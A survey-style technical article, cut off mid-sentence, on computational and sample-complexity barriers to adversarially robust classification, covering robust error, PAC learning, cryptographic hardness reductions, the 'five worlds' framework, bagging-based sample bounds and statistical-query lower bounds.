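# Computational barriers to adversarially robust learning

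## What robust learning asks for and what it means for it to be hard

Adversarially robust learning is the part of machine learning theory concerned with classifiers that stay correct when someone deliberately alters their inputs. A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, such as "spam" to an email or "abnormal" to a medical scan. In the early 2000s researchers showed that small edits could get a message past a spam filter. From 2013 onwards they found that changes too slight for a person to notice could change the output of image-recognition networks. Many defences followed, and stronger attacks broke many of them. Since 2018 theorists have studied a computational explanation, in which a robust classifier may exist and a modest amount of data may be enough to determine it, but no algorithm can find it in reasonable time. Limits on computation can also help the defender, because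 attackers face them too. Both lines of work borrow heavily from cryptography.

### Error with an attacker present

A learner receives random pairs (x, y) from an unknown distribution D, where x is an input and y is its label, 0 or 1. It then outputs a classifier h. The ordinary error of h is the probability that h(x) ≠ y on a new pair from D.

Robustness adds a perturbation set U(x), which contains all the altered versions of x that the attacker may produce. For images, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, give the standard choice: every picture in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than a small radius. For strings of bits the usual choice is every string within a given number of bit changes (the Hamming distance). The largest change allowed is the attacker's budget. The robust error of h is then

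R(h) = Pr over (x, y) from D [ there is a z in U(x) with h(z) ≠ y ].

The attacker sees x first and needs only one z in U(x) for which h(z) differs from the label of x. Since x normally belongs to U(x), robust error is at least as large as ordinary error. Some papers instead compare h(z) with the true label of z, which matters when the true label can change within U(x).

A classifier can have an ordinary error of zero and a robust error of one. Suppose the label is a fair coin flip and the input is seven copies of it, so that the only inputs are 0000000 and 1111111. A classifier that outputs the first bit has zero ordinary error, but an attacker with a budget of one flip can change that bit and cause a mistake every time, so its robust error is one. A classifier that takes a majority vote also has zero ordinary error, and its robust error stays at zero for any budget up to three. Both classifiers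 fit every possible sample perfectly, so an algorithm that only minimises training mistakes may return either.

Robust error is at most the ordinary error plus the boundary volume. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, define the boundary volume of a classifier as the probability that a random input lies within the budget of a point where the classifier gives a different answer. The first-bit rule has no ordinary error but a boundary volume of one.

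### Learning from few examples in reasonable time

The standard model of learning is the probably approximately correct (PAC) model, introduced by Leslie Valiant in 1984. It fixes a class of possible target functions. For every target in the class and every distribution over inputs, a PAC learner must output a classifier with error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ over its random sample. The number of examples it needs is its sample complexity. The learner is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the input. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) also applies this time bound to evaluating the classifier that the learner outputs, a condition that matters a good deal for robustness. Without it, an efficient learner could output a classifier that takes too long to evaluate.

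Servedio illustrates the model with conjunctions, which are ANDs of variables or their negations, such as "x₁ and not x₄". The learner begins with the conjunction of all n variables and their negations. For each positive example, it deletes every term that the example makes false. The remaining conjunction agrees with the whole sample.

Agreement with the sample is enough for a simple reason. A fixed classifier with error above ε survives m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is below e^(−εm). If the class H is finite, the chance that any bad classifier survives is at most |H| times that. Setting the product equal to δ gives

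m = (1/ε) (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

There are 3ⁿ conjunctions on n variables. With 20 variables, about 530 examples are enough to achieve an error of at most 5 percent with a failure probability of at most 1 percent. For infinite classes, the VC dimension plays the role of ln |H|. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way.

The formula also covers very rich classes. The number of Boolean circuits of polynomial size has a polynomial logarithm, so polynomially many examples are enough to determine a good circuit. The formula doesn't account for the computation needed to find that circuit. The argument assumes that a classifier that fits the sample has already been found, and the obvious way to find one is to try every circuit.

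The same counting argument works with an attacker present. If a finite class contains a perfectly robust classifier, the learner can pick any classifier in the class that makes no robust errors on the sample, and the bound on m does not change. Robust empirical risk minimization (RERM) chooses, from a given class, the classifier with the fewest robust errors on the sample. Adversarial training, the most successful practical defence, approximates RERM.

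The difficulty of the search can depend on what the learner may output. A proper learner must output a member of the given class, whereas an improper one may output any classifier that it can evaluate efficiently. Take formulas that are an OR of three conjunctions. One can turn any graph into a set of labelled strings, with one positive string per vertex and one negative string per edge, so that such a formula fits the strings exactly when the graph can be coloured with three colours and no two neighbours share a colour. An efficient proper learner would therefore solve this colouring problem, which has no known efficient algorithm. An improper learner can avoid the problem because the target can also be written as an AND of three-variable clauses. It treats each possible clause as a new variable and runs the elimination method above in polynomial time. The hardness here comes from the required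 output format, so a barrier to robust learning in general must also hold for improper learners.

### Hardness by reduction

Nobody can currently prove such a barrier outright. If P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, then finding a classifier that fits a sample would be easy for any reasonable class. A proof that learning is hard would therefore also prove P ≠ NP. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers had long seen this analogue as a warm-up for P versus NP. P ≠ NP remains open.

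Theorists get around this in two ways. One is to prove hardness unconditionally for a restricted kind of algorithm. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) does this for statistical query algorithms, which can access only approximate averages over the data, not individual examples. The other is reduction, which shows that an efficient learner could be used as a component in a program that solves some problem widely believed to be intractable. If that belief is correct, the learner does not exist.

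For improper learners, the intractable problem usually comes from cryptography. The graph-colouring argument fails when the learner may output anything, and NP-hardness concerns the worst input, whereas a learner only has to do well on average over its examples. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) places PAC learning between worst-case and average-case problems, because the target may be the worst in its class while accuracy is an average. Cryptographic assumptions make even a randomly chosen target hard to learn, which is more than the model requires. The paper instead derives lower bounds from NP-hardness, but these bounds count examples as well as time.

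Four notions from cryptography and coding theory do most of the work in robust learning.

Two families of distributions are computationally indistinguishable if every polynomial-time test accepts samples from each with nearly the same probability. The gap between the two probabilities must be negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the input length. The two distributions may still barely overlap, and a test with unlimited computing time may separate them almost perfectly.

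A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert on random inputs. Multiplying two large primes is the standard candidate, since inverting it means factoring the product. Most cryptography requires at least that one-way functions exist. This is a stronger assumption than that some problems are hard on average, because anyone who evaluates a one-way function produces a hard problem together with its solution.

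A pseudorandom function is a function F_k with a secret key k that no efficient algorithm can tell from a truly random function, even when the algorithm can query it at inputs of its choice. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed in the 1980s how to build such functions, and their construction can start from any one-way function. Valiant quickly saw that no efficient learner, proper or improper, can learn them. If an efficient learner could predict F_k from examples, we could run it on an unknown function and test its predictions on fresh inputs. The predictions would mostly be right for a pseudorandom function but right only about half the time for a truly random one, so the test would distinguish the two. Yet a learner with unlimited time needs only a number of examples proportional to n, by the formula above, because there are only 2ⁿ keys of n bits.

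An error-correcting code consists of an efficient encoder, which turns a message into a longer codeword, and an efficient decoder, which recovers the message after a limited number of changes anywhere in the codeword. The seven copies in the toy task are a code for a one-bit message, and majority vote is the decoder. Repeating every bit of a long message seven times works badly because an attacker can corrupt a bit by changing just four of its copies. Better codes spread the redundancy across the whole codeword. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) uses a code whose m-bit codewords are only a constant factor longer than the message and can be decoded after any m/8 changes.

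Hardness results proved by reduction depend on their assumptions. In a joint statement with OpenAI in December 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses do not affect the newer post-quantum standards. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that separate work by Anthropic slightly weakens the mathematics behind two of those newer standards, but poses no practical risk at present. A barrier that assumes only that some one-way function exists would survive the failure of any single candidate, unlike one that depends on a particular problem being hard.

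### Existence, evaluation and learning

"Robust classification is hard" can mean at least three things: no robust classifier exists, one exists as a mathematical function but no efficient program computes it, or an efficient program exists but no efficient algorithm finds it from examples. An efficient algorithm that finds such a program would rule out all three, but ruling out the first two does not guarantee that such an algorithm exists.

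*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives a short example of a robust classifier that no efficient algorithm can evaluate. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can tell from a uniformly random one. Suppose the generator stretches n/2 bits to n, and that inputs with label 1 are its outputs and inputs with label 0 are uniformly random strings. There are at most 2^(n/2) outputs, so at most about 2^(0.969n) strings lie within 0.1n bit changes of an output. For n = 1000, fewer than one random string in a billion is that close. The rule "answer 1 if some output lies within 0.05n changes" is therefore almost perfectly robust against an attacker who may change 5 percent of the bits. But evaluating it would mean recognising the generator's outputs, so every efficient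 classifier does little better than guessing.

In that example, ordinary classification is just as hard as robust classification. Adding a label bit, a single coordinate that contains the label, makes ordinary classification trivial until an attacker overwrites the bit. The first-bit rule in the toy task works the same way, and hardness results for robust learning use this construction repeatedly.

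The difference between evaluation and learning appears only over a family of tasks, because a learner for one fixed task with an efficient robust classifier could ignore its data and output that classifier. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn therefore define a task as a family of pairs of distributions, with one distribution per label in each pair, and require the learner to succeed on every pair. In cryptographic constructions, the pairs typically differ in a secret key.

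Degwekar and colleagues call a task hard if a single efficient attacker, fixed in advance, can keep every efficiently learned classifier's success rate to at most one half plus a negligible amount. A weaker definition would require only that every efficiently learned classifier have high robust error, but then the damaging alterations might exist without anyone being able to find them. The stricter definition makes their hard tasks more convincing, but also makes it harder to show that every hard task has to look like theirs.

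### Five possible worlds

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn listed four possible reasons why known classifiers are vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has yet found the right algorithm. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues noticed a fifth possibility, that a robust classifier exists but cannot be evaluated efficiently. Degwekar and colleagues described these five possibilities as "worlds".

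| World | Robust classifier exists | Efficient to evaluate | Few examples suffice | Efficient to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | | | |
| 2 | yes | no | | |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The toy task is in World 1 once the budget reaches four, because the attacker can then turn either input into 0001111. Fawzi and colleagues gave a less contrived case, in which a smooth function turns Gaussian noise into images and, for every classifier, most inputs are close to one it misclassifies. Bubeck and colleagues doubt that this case describes real images. People classify those robustly with few mistakes, which suggests that the function behind natural images is far less smooth than the result requires.

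World 2 contains the generator example. Degwekar and colleagues showed that it also contains tasks whose ordinary version is easy. They assumed only that some functions are hard to compute on average, and made no cryptographic assumption.

The evidence for World 3 is more limited than it once looked. Schmidt and colleagues described two Gaussian clusters in d dimensions that ordinary learning can separate with one example, while robust learning needs on the order of √d. But Hanneke and Shaeiri proved in September 2026 that in the worst case over distributions, robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. Such gaps can still arise for particular distributions.

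Cryptography bears most directly on World 4. Assuming only that one-way functions exist, Degwekar and colleagues constructed tasks on m-bit strings in which ordinary learning is easy and an efficient classifier is robust to changes in m/8 of the bits, but no efficient learner can find a robust classifier that does better than guessing.

World 5 includes tasks whose right algorithm exists but has not yet been discovered, so a long record of failed defences cannot rule it out. The strongest recent evidence for World 5 comes from Lange and colleagues, who study Gaussian data. They consider all functions whose boundary volume at radius r is at most Kr, for every r. In November 2026 they gave an algorithm whose output has accuracy within ε of the best in this class and boundary volume O(Kr). For fixed K and ε, it runs in time polynomial in the dimension d. Under those conditions, every robust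 function has a robust approximation that is efficient to compute and to learn. This rules out Worlds 2 and 4 if one accepts the constant-factor loss in robustness. The result does not contradict the generator example, whose inputs are far from Gaussian.

Degwekar and colleagues warn that the boundaries between the worlds are coarse, because polynomial time only roughly captures what is feasible. For example, under Gaussian data, K for convex sets can grow like d^(1/4). The running time of the new algorithm then has roughly √d in the exponent, which is no longer polynomial. This difficulty is not due to the attacker, since statistical query algorithms already need at least 2^(c√d) steps, for some constant c > 0, to match the best convex set on noisy labels when robustness is not required.

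## How many examples robust learning needs

The proofs that robustness needs no extra data in the worst case rely on learners that combine many classifiers, and finding each classifier may be intractable.

### Finite families of classifiers

The counting argument in the previous section assumed that some classifier in the class makes no robust errors. Bubeck and colleagues extended it to tasks where even the best classifier makes a few. Suppose a finite set F contains, for every task in a family, a classifier with robust error at most β. RERM over F then finds a classifier with robust error at most β + γ from a number of examples of order

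((β + γ)/γ²) ln |F|.

On m random examples, a classifier's observed robust error typically differs from its true robust error p by about √(p/m). The largest deviation over all of F is about √(p ln |F| / m). Once m reaches the size above, which doesn't depend on how large the perturbation set is, a classifier with robust error above β + γ is unlikely to have a lower observed robust error than the best classifier in F.

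For a set F of 2^1000 classifiers, ln |F| is about 693. With β and γ both equal to 1 percent, the factor in front of the logarithm is 200, so about 140,000 examples are enough if the hidden constant is one. Trying every classifier would take about 10^301 steps.

Many families are continuous, so F would be infinite. Bubeck and colleagues handle these by choosing finitely many representative tasks so that every task in the family is close to at least one of them. For data that a neural network generates from random noise, the logarithm of the number of representatives is at most on the order of the number of weights times the number of layers, times a logarithmic factor. This is polynomial, but it can be large. With the same error levels and constants set to one, the upper bound for a generator with a million weights and ten layers is roughly 20 billion examples. The true requirement may be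 far smaller.

### A class of VC dimension one that defeats RERM

A class of classifiers shatters a set of points if it can label them in every possible way, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. For example, the rules "answer 1 if the number exceeds t, otherwise 0" have VC dimension one. They shatter any single number but no pair, because no threshold gives 1 to the smaller number and 0 to the larger. Linear classifiers through the origin in d dimensions have VC dimension d.

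By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension d produces at most (eq/d)^d different labellings of q points when q is at least d. This bound grows polynomially in q, whereas the number of possible labellings is 2^q. We can therefore bound the number of examples ordinary learning needs by counting labellings instead of classifiers. It follows that any rule that picks a classifier from the class that makes no mistakes on the training examples needs at most a logarithmic factor more examples than the best possible learner.

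This guarantee fails for robust empirical risk minimization (RERM). Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro's *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (2019) constructs a class of VC dimension one that no proper learner can learn robustly. The construction starts with 3m inputs whose perturbation sets do not overlap. For every choice of m of these inputs, the class contains one classifier that is vulnerable on exactly those m. The classifier labels one altered version of each vulnerable input, taken from that input's perturbation set, as 0 and labels every other point as 1. No two classifiers label the same point 0.

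The VC dimension is one because shattering two points would require the labellings (0, 0) and (0, 1). Two different classifiers would have to label the first point 0, which the construction rules out.

Now suppose the data is drawn uniformly from 2m of the inputs, which are chosen in secret and all have label 1. The classifier that is vulnerable only on the other m inputs has zero robust error. A learner with m examples leaves at least m of the 2m inputs unseen and cannot tell them from the m inputs outside the data. A proper learner must still output a classifier that is vulnerable on m inputs. On average, at least a quarter of the data falls on those vulnerable inputs, so the robust error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Montasser and colleagues combined such classes for every m into a single class of VC dimension one for which no number of examples is enough for a proper learner.

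The rule "always answer 1" solves each of these tasks perfectly, but a proper learner is not allowed to output it. An improper learner can produce it by taking a majority vote of any three classifiers from the 3m-input construction, since at most one of them answers 0 at any point.

The class is artificial, and Montasser and colleagues left open whether the same failure occurs for natural classes of neural networks. Hanneke and Shaeiri cite a result that proper learners can still fail at VC dimension one under a more lenient comparison, where they only have to match classifiers that are robust to a larger perturbation budget.

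### Voting among robust classifiers

Montasser and colleagues also showed that for every class of finite VC dimension d and every perturbation set, some improper learner succeeds. Their 2019 bound on the number of examples grew with d times the dual VC dimension d*, which reverses the roles of inputs and classifiers. It is the size of the largest set of classifiers for which every assignment of labels occurs at some input. The dual dimension equals d for linear classifiers but can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, so the bound was exponential in d for some classes. The learner also called RERM about m^d times on m examples.

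*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, August 2026) reduced the bound to a linear function of d with a much simpler algorithm. It uses bagging, a standard technique that trains the same method on many random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote. For each resample, the algorithm takes an initial stretch of the data of random length and draws examples from it with replacement. It then runs RERM on the resample to get a classifier.

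Voting helps because a single altered input must fool about half of the voters, whereas an attacker who faces one classifier can search for its particular weak point. Suppose a rule, fixed in advance, picks one altered version of every input. Classifying the chosen versions is an ordinary learning problem with VC dimension at most d, so RERM classifiers trained on random samples rarely err on them. This holds for every fixed rule, including the one that picks the version that fools the largest share of voters.

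Hanneke and Shaeiri reached the same bound independently in September 2026 and also obtained the best possible rate when no classifier in the class is perfectly robust. Their method, binomial bagging, runs RERM on each of the 2^m subsets of the m training examples and takes the majority vote of the resulting classifiers.

### Why the vote makes at most 60d errors

The proof for the perfectly robust case starts with m examples on which some classifier in the class makes no robust errors. Each example is removed in turn, and a vote among classifiers that RERM returns on subsets of the remaining examples is tested for a robust error on the removed one. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that these votes make robust errors on at most 60d of the m examples, however large m is.

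Each of the q examples has an altered version z_i that the vote gets wrong. Half of the 2^m subsets omit example i, and at least half of those produce a classifier that errs on z_i. So for at least a quarter of all subsets A, the classifier h_A errs on z_i. Averaged over subsets, h_A therefore errs on at least q/4 of the points z_i.

It follows that at least 1/16 of the subsets produce a classifier that errs on q/5 or more of the points. If the share were smaller, the average number of errors would be less than

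(1/16) q + (15/16)(q/5) = q/4.

By Sauer's lemma, if q is at least d, these classifiers can produce at most (eq/d)^d patterns of right and wrong answers on the q points. So some pattern with at least q/5 errors must come from at least 2^m / (16 (eq/d)^d) different subsets.

But RERM makes no robust errors on the examples it trains on. If h_A errs on z_i, then A omits example i. All subsets that produce the same pattern must therefore omit the same q/5 or more examples, and at most 2^(m − q/5) subsets do so. Comparing the two counts gives

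2^(q/5) ≤ 16 (eq/d)^d.

At q = 60d, the left side is 4096^d and the right side is about 16 × 163^d, which is smaller for every d ≥ 1. The left side also grows faster as q increases further, so q cannot exceed 60d.

To turn this into a bound on robust error, train on m − 1 random examples and test on one more. Each of the m examples is equally likely to be the test example, so the expected robust error is at most 60d/m. To guarantee a low error with high probability, Hanneke and Shaeiri form votes from many initial stretches of the sample and take the majority of those votes. The resulting learner needs on the order of

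(d + ln(1/δ))/ε

examples for robust error ε with failure probability δ.

When every classifier in the class makes some robust errors, a threshold of one half is too crude. The learner instead uses the fraction of voters that output 1 as a score, averages these scores over initial segments of the sample, and chooses the threshold with the fewest robust errors on held-out data. Its robust error is within ε of the best in the class after on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples. Montasser's bound for this case has extra logarithmic factors.

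Hanneke and Shaeiri's two rates are optimal up to constants, because ordinary learning is the special case in which the attacker can change nothing, and it already needs that many examples. The rates don't hold under the stricter definition, which compares h(z) with the true label of z and can require more data.

Some perturbation sets can also make learning much easier than these bounds suggest. Montasser and colleagues consider an attacker who can replace any input with any other. Only a constant classifier can then be robust, so if a perfectly robust classifier exists, one labeled example is enough to identify it. This holds even for the class of all functions, which has infinite VC dimension on an infinite input space.

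### A Gaussian task where robustness costs more data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) sets up the two-cluster task from World 3 as follows. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input is yθ plus Gaussian noise, where θ is an unknown vector of length √d in d dimensions, so a typical coordinate has size 1. The noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of order d^(1/4). The attacker may change every coordinate by up to ε.

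One example (x, y) is enough for ordinary learning. The learner sets w = yx and classifies a new input by the sign of its inner product with w. θ contributes a term of size d to this inner product, and the random part is smaller if the standard deviation is a small enough multiple of d^(1/4).

The attacker can shift the inner product by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates of w. With one example, those coordinates have size about d^(1/4), so the shift is about ε d^(5/4), which exceeds the signal unless ε is below roughly d^(−1/4). Averaging n examples shrinks the noise in each coordinate of w by a factor of √n. For a small constant ε, on the order of ε²√d examples are then enough for robustness.

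No other algorithm can do much better. Schmidt and colleagues proved that with fewer than about ε²√d / ln d examples, every learner has expected robust error close to one half, even with unlimited computing time. With so little data, the best estimate of θ has coordinates no larger than ε. The attacker can subtract this estimate from inputs with label +1 and add it to inputs with label −1. Given the training data, both classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can separate them.

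The result is compatible with the 2026 bounds because those concern the hardest distribution for a class. Linear classifiers through the origin have VC dimension d, so at a fixed accuracy their hardest distribution requires on the order of d examples even without an attacker. With 10,000 coordinates, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the Gaussian task needs one example for ordinary learning and about 100 for robust learning, while the hardest distribution needs about 10,000. Bubeck and colleagues had already noted that the Gaussian task amounts to choosing among about 2^d distributions, so their bound for RERM also gives on the order of d examples.

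The size of the gap depends on details of the data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose coordinates are all +1 or −1, each only slightly correlated with the label. Linear classifiers again need on the order of √d examples to withstand changes comparable to that correlation. But rounding each coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, and after this step one example is enough. In their experiments, a similar thresholding step greatly reduced the data needed for robustness on MNIST, a set of nearly black-and-white handwritten digits, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

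Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 that fitted the training set even under attack. On test images, its accuracy was about 87 percent without an attack but only 47 percent with one. They suggested that the dataset may be too small for a standard network to learn robustly. The experiment cannot show whether they are right, because adversarial training approximates robust empirical risk minimization (RERM), which can overfit where a vote among several predictors would not. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether voting among adversarially trained networks would narrow the gap between training and test accuracy under attack.

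### The cost of calling RERM

Exact binomial bagging calls RERM 2^m times, which is too many for any realistic sample. A random selection of voters can replace the full vote, but it must stay close to the full vote at every input simultaneously, since an attacker could exploit any input where the two differ. About d* voters are enough for this, plus a term that grows with the logarithm of the required confidence. Ordinary learning only needs the vote to be right on average, and Montasser notes that three calls to a non-robust version of the oracle are then enough for an optimal learner.

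Montasser also proved that the dependence on d* is unavoidable in general. For every VC dimension d and every sample size, he constructed classes with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which any learner that makes fewer than d* calls can have robust error above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3. At d = 10, 2,046 calls may be too few, and at d = 20, about two million may be too few.

In the proof, if fewer than d* classifiers are returned, there is always a pair of inputs that need opposite labels but that each classifier labels the same way. The construction splits the inputs into many blocks and scrambles each block independently. Test examples mostly come from blocks absent from the training data, so the learner has almost no information about which input in the pair needs which label, however it combines the returned classifiers.

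This lower bound applies to learners that can access the class only through the oracle. A learner that exploits the structure of a known class might need fewer calls. d* is also modest for many natural classes. It equals d for linear classifiers and is polynomial in d for feed-forward networks with threshold activations.

A single run of RERM is enough when perturbation sets are not too large. If an attacker has at most k altered versions of each input, the run needs about d ln(k)/ε examples, up to further logarithmic factors, by a bound of Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour that Montasser cites. For strings of 1,000 bits with up to ten changes, k is about 2.7 × 10^23, but ln k is only about 54.

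The remaining computation is RERM itself, which has to search over classifiers and check each one on every altered version of every training example. Even for linear classifiers, this can be efficient or intractable depending on the perturbation set. If RERM is efficient, d* is polynomial, and the class contains a perfectly robust classifier, bagging gives an efficient robust learner. A task in World 4 has an efficient robust classifier that no efficient algorithm can learn. If that classifier is perfectly robust, RERM must therefore be intractable over every class of efficiently computable classifiers that contains it and has polynomial VC and dual VC dimension.

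## A task that learning from averages cannot solve robustly

Bubeck and colleagues were the first to link adversarial examples to limits on computation. They constructed a task that is easy to learn when there is no attacker. A modest number of examples contains enough information to learn the task robustly, but no statistical query algorithm can do so in reasonable time.

### The statistical query model

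Michael Kearns introduced the statistical query model in the 1990s. The learner chooses a function ψ that maps every labelled input (x, y) to a value between 0 and 1, and instead of examples it receives an oracle's estimate of the average of ψ over the distribution. The oracle may return any number within the precision τ of the true average, so a proof of a lower bound can use the least helpful answer.

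A learner with real data can imitate the oracle by averaging ψ over a sample. Answering T queries to precision τ takes roughly T/τ² examples, so a single query takes about 10,000 examples at precision 0.01 and about 10¹² at precision 10⁻⁶.

Gradient descent fits the statistical query model because each coordinate of the gradient is an average over the data. Logistic regression and support vector machines also fit, since both minimise an average loss. *SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2024) adds spectral methods, moment methods and many forms of local search. Whether gradient descent fits depends on how coarsely its gradients are rounded. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) proves that stochastic gradient descent, which averages over small batches, is no more powerful than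 statistical queries when its gradients are coarse enough for the batch size. With sufficiently precise gradients, it can simulate any algorithm that learns from examples.

Nearest-neighbour classification doesn't learn from averages, because it compares a new input with individual examples. Neither does Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations. Suppose the label is the parity of a secret subset of 100 bits, which is 1 when an odd number of those bits are 1. Each example is then a linear equation modulo 2 about the subset, and elimination usually solves the system after slightly more than 100 examples. A statistical query learner with a precision of one in a million needs on the order of 10¹⁸ queries, because any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, and a single query at precision τ can detect at most about 1/τ² of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible parities.

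### Layers that look Gaussian on average

Bubeck and colleagues hide the secret in their task in a similar way, but with real numbers. They start with two distributions A and B on the real line whose first m moments match those of the standard Gaussian, where the j-th moment is the average of the j-th power. Yet values drawn from A are almost never close to values drawn from B.

A small example shows that this is possible. Let A take the values −1 and +1 with probability 1/2 each. Let B take the value 0 with probability 2/3 and the values −√3 and +√3 with probability 1/6 each. Both have mean 0, variance 1 and third moment 0, like the standard Gaussian, so every cubic polynomial has the same average under all three distributions. Every value of A is still at least 0.7 away from every value of B. A and B first differ in the fourth moment, which is 1 for A and 3 for both B and the Gaussian.

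These values are the roots of the second and third Hermite polynomials, a standard family associated with the Gaussian. For larger m, A uses the roots of the m-th polynomial and B the roots of the next one. A classical result on numerical integration gives probabilities for the k roots of the k-th polynomial that match the first 2k − 1 Gaussian moments. The roots for A and those for B are at least a constant times 1/√m apart. Bubeck and colleagues then shrink the values slightly, to keep the variance at one, and add Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1/m to each. The noise is much smaller than the gaps, so the probability that it moves a value across a gap is exponentially small in m.

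To build inputs in d dimensions, they pick k perpendicular directions at random and keep them secret. The coordinates along these directions come from A if the label is 0 and from B if it is 1. All other coordinates are standard Gaussian noise. Along a hidden direction the data lies in thin parallel layers, while along most other directions it looks Gaussian.

Anyone who knows the hidden directions can classify robustly and quickly by projecting an input onto them and checking whether most of the k coordinates lie near layers of A or layers of B. To fool this classifier, an attacker must move a constant fraction of those coordinates by about 1/√m each, a Euclidean distance of order √(k/m). Earlier work by Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart used one hidden direction, which would give a robustness radius of only about 1/√m.

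The last ingredient is an extra coordinate that serves as a real-valued version of the label bit, equal to 0 for label 0 and to a small number ρ for label 1. Logistic regression easily finds a linear classifier that compares this coordinate with ρ/2, but an attacker whose budget exceeds ρ can overwrite it. A robust classifier must therefore solve the hidden-subspace problem without using this coordinate.

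### What the theorem guarantees

For all sufficiently small constants ρ and γ, Bubeck and colleagues obtain a family of such tasks in d dimensions with these properties:

- Almost all inputs have length at most of order √d.
- A polynomial-time algorithm learns a linear classifier that is accurate without an attacker.
- Every task has a classifier that withstands changes of Euclidean length of order 1/√γ, with robust error at most 2^(−d^Ω(γ)). On the order of d examples are enough to find one with robust error 1 percent, by the bound for robust empirical risk minimization.
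- For any budget above ρ, a statistical query learner needs at least 2^(d^Ω(1)) queries to reach a robust error of 1 percent, even when the oracle's precision is 2^(−d^Ω(γ)).

Here Ω(γ) stands for an exponent of at least a constant times γ, and Ω(1) for a positive constant. No sample of polynomial size could supply answers this precise, so the learner in the theorem gets more precise answers than it would in practice. The theorem also counts only queries and allows unlimited computation between them. The learner could still search exhaustively, using one query to test each candidate subspace, but the number of candidates is exponential.

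The task is already hard at a tiny budget, although a classifier exists that withstands a much larger one. The larger budget can even grow with the dimension d, up to log^0.49 d, if the lower bound covers somewhat less precise oracles. Even then, for d equal to one million and ignoring constants, the budget is only about 3.6, while a typical input has length 1,000. A similar theorem holds when the budget limits the change to each coordinate separately, after a linear transformation that spreads every input over all coordinates.

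### Why matching moments blinds the learner

For a single hidden direction v, averaging a query over all the other directions leaves a function of the position t along v. If that function is a polynomial of degree at most m, its average is the same under A, B and the Gaussian. Only finer variation along v can produce a difference, and a bounded query cannot vary that finely along many unrelated directions at once.

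The proof makes this precise by measuring how far two hidden distributions depart from the Gaussian in the same way. Let p be the Gaussian density, and let p_u and p_v be the densities with A hidden along the unit vectors u and v. Their correlation is

χ(u, v) = ∫ p_u(x) p_v(x) / p(x) dx − 1 = Σ_{j>m} a_j² (u·v)^j,

where a_j is the average under A of the j-th Hermite polynomial, suitably scaled. The terms up to j = m vanish because the moments match. In 10,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have an inner product of about 0.01. With 19 matched moments, the first term that can survive contains the factor 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. Distributions hidden along different directions are therefore almost uncorrelated, like different parities, and one query can detect only a tiny fraction of them.

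To hide k directions, Bubeck and colleagues take an exponentially large family of subspaces that are nearly perpendicular to one another. They bound the correlation between any two of the resulting distributions by m^O(k) · d^(−Ω(m)). The second factor comes from the matched moments. The first comes from hiding k directions at once, and it forces k to stay below about m log d / log m. The robust radius √(k/m) therefore cannot exceed about √(log d / log m) in this construction.

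The oracle can then answer every query as if both labels came from the same standard Gaussian. For most subspaces in the family, these answers stay within the allowed error until the learner has made exponentially many queries. Until then, the learner has no information that separates the labels, so its classifier does little better than guessing.

### An algorithm outside the model

Bubeck and colleagues believed their task is hard for every efficient algorithm. They argued that distances to the two classes have nearly the same distribution, which suggests that nearest neighbours needs exponentially many examples. They also noted that the only problems known to be exponentially hard for statistical queries but solvable in polynomial time, such as parities, involved linear equations over finite fields. Since their task uses real numbers, they wrote that an efficient algorithm for it would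 be "a remarkable breakthrough in SQ theory".

In December 2021, two groups independently found polynomial-time algorithms for a related real-valued task (Diakonikolas and Kane, *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction*; Zadik, Song and colleagues, *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering*). Both groups used the Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász (LLL) algorithm, which finds short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions.

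In the simplest case there is one hidden direction v, and every input has an exact integer as its coordinate along v. Any d + 1 inputs in d dimensions satisfy a linear relation

c₁x₁ + … + c_{d+1}x_{d+1} = 0,

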